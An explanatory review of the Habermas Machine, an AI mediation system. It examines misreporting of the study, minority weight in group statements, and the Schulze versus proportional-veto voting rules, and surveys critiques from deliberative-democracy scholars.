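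Publicity for the researchers' later appearances repeated the strong claims. In February 2025 Tessler and Bakker spoke at Northeastern University at a Burnes Center for Social Change event called *The Peacemaking Machine*. According to the announcement, they would explain how the system had "outperformed human mediators" while helping groups reach consensus. The GovLab's write-up of the talk, also titled *The Peacemaking Machine*, states that AI mediation "ensures all voices are considered". The machine receives every member's opinion, but nothing in its design guarantees that each one will influence the statement it selects.

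The academic literature also contains errors. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, a chapter in a handbook on democracy and AI, describes the study as using a representative sample of 5,734 UK residents in April and May 2023. Those dates and that kind of sampling apply only to the citizens' assembly, whose 200 members made up about 3.5% of all participants.

According to Sharoff, the machine was also meant to assess the quality of arguments and identify fallacies. It had no such function, and a fallacious statement that everybody liked would have scored well. Sharoff also writes that views converged more than in "unmediated discussions", which the study did not include.

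On other points the chapter is more careful than much of the press. Sharoff reports that opinions moved toward the majority more often than toward the minority. He also discusses the study alongside a survey of 1,850 people in Germany, in which respondents, particularly those already sceptical of AI, were less willing to take part in deliberation if an AI would facilitate it.

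## Objections: minority views and what counts as deliberation

A group can become more united because its statement took everyone's views into account, or because the dissenters conceded. Members disagreed at the start of about 77% of the rounds in the three main cohorts (803 of 1,047), so Tessler and colleagues could check what happened to the minority. The statements gave minority views weight at least in proportion to the minority's size, but people still moved toward the majority more often than away from it.

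### How much weight the minority had

To measure the weight of minority opinions, the team used the same kind of line from "disagree" to "agree" as in their test for bias in the citizens' assembly. The sentence encoder represents each text as 768 numbers, which one can treat as a point in space. For each question they encoded one sentence that agreed with a position, such as "We should raise taxes", and one that disagreed with it. The line between the two points served as a scale. If $a$ is the "agree" point, $d$ the "disagree" point and $x$ any other text, the standard formula for the position of $x$ on the line is

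$$s(x) = \frac{(x-d)\cdot(a-d)}{\lVert a-d\rVert^2}$$

This gives 0 for the "disagree" sentence and 1 for the "agree" sentence. The team then modelled the position of each group statement as a weighted average of the members' positions, with weights that add up to 1. The minority weight is the sum of the minority members' weights. For one dissenter in a group of five, a proportionate weight would be 0.2.

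Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their weight in the first statements was 0.29. In the revised statements it rose to 0.36, with a standard error of 0.03. Tessler and colleagues think the first statement tends to suit the majority, which prompts critiques from the minority, and these move the revision toward the minority's view. The shift is modest, roughly 7% of the distance between the two camps.

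The scale measures only how far a text leans to one side, so a statement could have a perfectly proportionate position on it without mentioning any of the dissenters' reasons.

Opinions, by contrast, moved toward the majority, which grew in 29 to 32% of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26%. Because the majority had more members who could leave, the minority would have grown more often if everyone had been equally likely to switch. A rough calculation that leaves out neutral answers suggests that members of the minority were well over twice as likely to switch as members of the majority.

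People in the control group also read each other's opinions, and agreement there did not rise, which is evidence against the idea that dissenters gave way because they discovered they were outnumbered. The team also found no association between how many of a group's statements leaned toward the majority and how far its members moved that way (a coefficient of 0.058, with a standard error of 0.07). A statement that is generous to dissenters may make it easier for them to join the majority, which would make the two findings consistent, but the study did not test this.

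### A slight majority and an insulting statement

Chooi and colleagues object that the minority weight is only an average. A weight of 0.29 could result from giving every minority its proportional share of influence, or from ignoring most minorities and strongly favouring a few. In any single group, the Schulze method still lets a slight majority override everyone else.

In their example, a language model drafts 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. The voters see the neutral statements as interchangeable, and slightly more than half of the voters prefer the insult. The insult therefore beats each neutral statement head to head and wins. The 99 neutral drafts count for no more than one because the method is designed to ignore copies. The same could happen with the machine's 16 drafts and a group of five if one draft were insulting and three members preferred it.

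Chooi and colleagues would instead require the winner to lie in the proportional veto core, an idea that the economist Hervé Moulin published in 1981. Every coalition of voters can block statements in proportion to its size. With $n$ voters and $m$ statements, a coalition of $t$ voters can block a statement if there are more than $m(1-t/n)$ other statements that all its members prefer to it. The core consists of the statements that no coalition can block. For five people and 16 drafts, the rule works out as follows.

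| Size of coalition | Drafts that all its members must prefer to the one they block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 13 |
| 2 | 10 |
| 3 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 |

In the example, either of the two people who dislike the insult could block it alone, since each prefers all 15 other drafts. The members can find a statement in the core simply by taking turns striking out their least favourite draft until one is left. With 16 drafts, each of the five would strike out three.

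This protection depends heavily on what the model drafts. Suppose a faulty model wrote 15 versions of the insult and one neutral statement, and three of the five people wanted the neutral one. The Schulze method would choose the neutral statement, but under the veto rule the other two people could block it because they prefer the 15 other drafts. Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the drafts must be broadly acceptable to the voters, but that condition is hard to meet when a company has trained the model.

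### What the simulations found

Chooi and colleagues tested the voting rules on simulated people. For each of six American political topics, they had a language model play 100 invented personas, write one statement for each, and rank all 100 statements from each persona's point of view. They applied the voting rules to only 20 voters and 20 statements at a time, then calculated how far the winning statement was from the full population's veto core, with 0 meaning inside it.

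On abortion, the average distance from the standard was 0.0008 for a veto rule, 0.0108 for the Schulze method and 0.0609 for a statement picked at random. On the other five topics, the Schulze method scored between 0.003 and 0.004, and the veto rule never scored above 0.0014. The Schulze method therefore did many times worse than the veto rule, but it missed the standard by at most about one percentage point. The rules performed in a similar order on real rankings from PrefLib, a public library of preference data.

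These results are weak evidence of how often the Habermas Machine overrides a minority. Each simulated statement represented one persona, whereas the machine drafts statements meant to suit a whole group. Nobody has checked how many of the machine's actual winning statements a minority could have blocked.

The simulations support having some kind of vote. On abortion, a language model that wrote a common-ground statement from 20 statements and the voters' rankings scored 0.003. When all the voters were conservative, its score worsened to 0.198, while the veto rule's score stayed at 0.0013. A model that writes well for the general population may therefore do badly for an unusual group.

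The objection also concerns the vote count, which the designers could replace. In their 2026 follow-up, Tessler and colleagues describe it as an adjustable component and suggest that a different rule could deliberately amplify minority voices. Chooi and colleagues likewise propose putting a veto rule inside the machine.

A new voting rule would give a lone dissenter only limited help. When five real people vote on four statements, the formula gives a single person no veto, and two people can block a statement only if both rank it last. A lone dissenter would have a veto only in the simulated election, where the reward model predicts everyone's preferences. Tessler and colleagues warn that these predictions may be worse for people who write in non-standard English or struggle to express their views. They suggest letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings. A voting rule also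 cannot select a compromise that the model never drafted, and the 2024 system did nothing to make its drafts diverse beyond avoiding exact duplicates.

### Deliberation without argument

Some critics deny that the procedure is deliberation, so even a perfectly fair vote would not satisfy them. According to the theory of deliberative democracy, collective decisions become legitimate through public reasoning among free and equal citizens. In *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025), Nicolás Palomo Hernández points out that participants only write opinions and evaluate the machine's statements, both in private, and never defend a view against another member's objection. He argues that if they change their minds, it is because the machine imposed a text that it predicted they would accept, not because their peers persuaded them.

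He is right that participants never argue with each other, but "imposed" goes beyond the evidence. People usually gave reasons with their opinions, and the machine could pass those reasons on, so members may have persuaded each other through the statement. Tessler and colleagues report that, in surveys after the sessions, participants almost never felt unwanted pressure to adopt a view and usually felt they had influenced the outcome, though self-reports can miss influence that people don't notice. Still, it is a disadvantage that if the machine leaves out someone's best argument, that person can complain in a critique, but the other members will never read it.

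Palomo Hernández also accuses the designers of a utilitarian idea of fairness, in which the best statement is the one with the highest average predicted agreement. This describes the 2022 predecessor, but the Habermas Machine combines people's rankings instead of adding up their satisfaction. The change may have made things worse for some minorities, because a head-to-head count leaves out how strongly people object to a statement, which an average can reflect. His broader objection, which applies to both systems, is that they take people's preferences as given and look for a text that satisfies them, whereas deliberation is supposed to make people question their preferences.

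Another objection is that the researchers and a language model, not the participants, supplied the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Palomo Hernández contrasts this with the political scientist Robert Dahl's principle that the members of a democratic association should control its agenda. He notes that one example asked whether to "further increase" corporate taxes, which could imply that they had already risen a lot. But he concedes that choosing the questions is not strictly part of the machine, and that a group could use it on its own questions. The objection therefore applies to the experiments and limits what they can show, because participants might have found much less common ground on the questions that the researchers removed.

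### Openness to agreement

The machine's name is disputed. Palomo Hernández thinks that Tessler and colleagues misunderstood the role of agreement in Habermas's theory. On his reading, Habermas requires people to enter a discussion open to agreement rather than merely trying to get their way, but doesn't require them to reach agreement. A discussion can end in disagreement without having failed, and any agreement must stay open to challenge. He argues that the machine has no way to end with the conclusion that people's positions are irreconcilable.

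Tessler and colleagues partly anticipated this in the 2024 paper. They write that a group statement need not express a single view, and that people may endorse it as a form of "settled disagreement" reached through a fair process. In the follow-up they add that a statement could set out what a group agrees on and what still divides it. They also regard the machine's statements as proposals that people may reject.

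The machine could report a disagreement accurately, but its training did not specifically reward that. The team trained it to maximise endorsement, meaning personal agreement with a statement. In a group split 3 to 2 on the voting age, a statement that reports the split accurately might do well if people value accuracy, but a vague one about the importance of young people's voices could easily do better. Maximising endorsement also fits poorly with the follow-up's definition of common ground, which includes things that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without personally believing them. In the 2024 article, Tessler and colleagues do not say how many of the statements recorded a disagreement.

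Volpe, in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, is more sympathetic and accepts that AI can benefit deliberation, but questions what kind of agreement a consensus generator produces, whether it is morally inclusive, and what idea of rationality it contains. Volpe sees these as practical questions too, because they concern people's autonomy in a future with AI.

### What the study did not measure

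In his essay for Communications of the ACM, Henrik Skaug Sætra argues that the most meaningful democratic work happens in the friction between people that the machine removes. Disagreements and emotional reactions help people understand what others value. He criticises the researchers for measuring agreement and endorsement but not trust, empathy or mutual respect. Without those measures, nobody can tell whether the participants came to understand their opponents or only found wording that both sides could accept.

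This is probably the most useful of the theoretical objections, because an experiment could settle it. Researchers could ask participants how they regard people on the other side before and after a session, and compare the results for the machine with those for a live conversation.

Tessler and colleagues largely concede the point in the follow-up, which cites Sætra. They agree that private, anonymous mediation limits trust, empathy and reciprocity, and that a policy people support in principle may fail in practice if they don't trust each other. But they argue that how much these matter depends on the purpose. People may need trust to resolve a conflict but not to agree on the text of a document. Privacy can also help people say what they really think. And if a digital process can include far more people, one should weigh what its participants lose against what people excluded from a small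 assembly lose. This last argument depends on the machine working with large groups.

Cohen and Kugelberg (2025) raise a different concern in *AI Mediators May Change Deliberative Outcomes*, a letter to *Science*. Participants may have trusted the system because they thought it was objective, without understanding design choices such as the ranking method. These choices matter because, as the insulting-statement example shows, the same ballots can produce a different winner under a different rule.

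### Parties, companies and institutions

Oleart and Palomo Hernández (2025), in *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation*, reject the aim of improving citizens' assemblies with technology. They call the machine "deliberation without citizens", but they also criticize the assemblies themselves for treating people as individuals and sidelining parties, trade unions and social movements. They think making such a process faster or larger would not help. They also object that a few large companies own most AI, and suspect that Google benefits from appearing to serve democracy.

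Much of the critics' direct evidence isn't about the Habermas Machine. At a 2023 European Union citizens' panel on virtual worlds that they observed, the organisers gave participants virtual-reality goggles for an online session. The goggles added little and created obstacles for older people, but this doesn't show that a machine for drafting statements is pointless. The critics' suspicion about Google's motives is also hard to test, but their concern about ownership doesn't depend on motives, since whoever trains the machine chooses its data and its voting rule. Tessler and colleagues leave open who should train and run such a system.

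The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik make a related point in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), a commentary that *Science* published in the same issue as the study. Ball, in *Can science save democracy*, reports their argument that anyone trying to protect democracy must pay as much attention to institutions, election rules and political elites as to how individuals behave. This limits what even a perfect version of the machine could achieve, because citizens who find common ground still need institutions that act on it.

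### Facts, sincerity and a thousand people

Tessler and colleagues also acknowledge that without fact-checking, a misinformed group may get a misinformed statement. In the 2024 paper they defend this as a feature of democratic processes generally, but citizens' assemblies normally hear from experts before they deliberate. In the follow-up they propose adding an AI assistant that answers participants' questions from balanced, vetted material, or helps them challenge each other's factual claims. They recognise that the assistant could manipulate people or steer them toward a predetermined conclusion.

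The machine also relies on participants being sincere. Rankings limit what anyone can gain by exaggerating in the vote, but opinions and critiques are free text. If critiques pull the revised statement toward the people who complain, someone who is already fairly content may have a reason to complain anyway. The experiments gave participants little reason to try this, since no policy depended on the result. Tessler and colleagues call for research into how people could manipulate the system when the stakes are real.

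Statements written for large groups risk being bland, and nobody can easily verify that a statement based on 1,000 opinions reflects them, or that the model didn't invent some. Tessler and colleagues therefore suggest working in layers, with a thousand residents divided among 100 virtual tables of ten. The machine would write a statement for each table, combine those statements in ten clusters of ten, and then combine the results into one. Residents could inspect the statements at every level and see where something was lost.

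Layers can distort a result, though, as districts do in elections. If each level passed on only its majority's view, six people could decide their table's view, six tables their cluster's, and six clusters the final result. If they were seated in the right places, 216 of the 1,000 residents could then decide the outcome. A 30% minority spread evenly across the tables would lose at every table, and its view would not reach the second level. The machine's statements mix views instead of reporting only the majority's, so the real distortion would probably be smaller. But the minority weights of 0.29 and 0.36 come from a single level, in groups of up to five, and Tessler and colleagues have not tested whether a minority's view would survive three levels.
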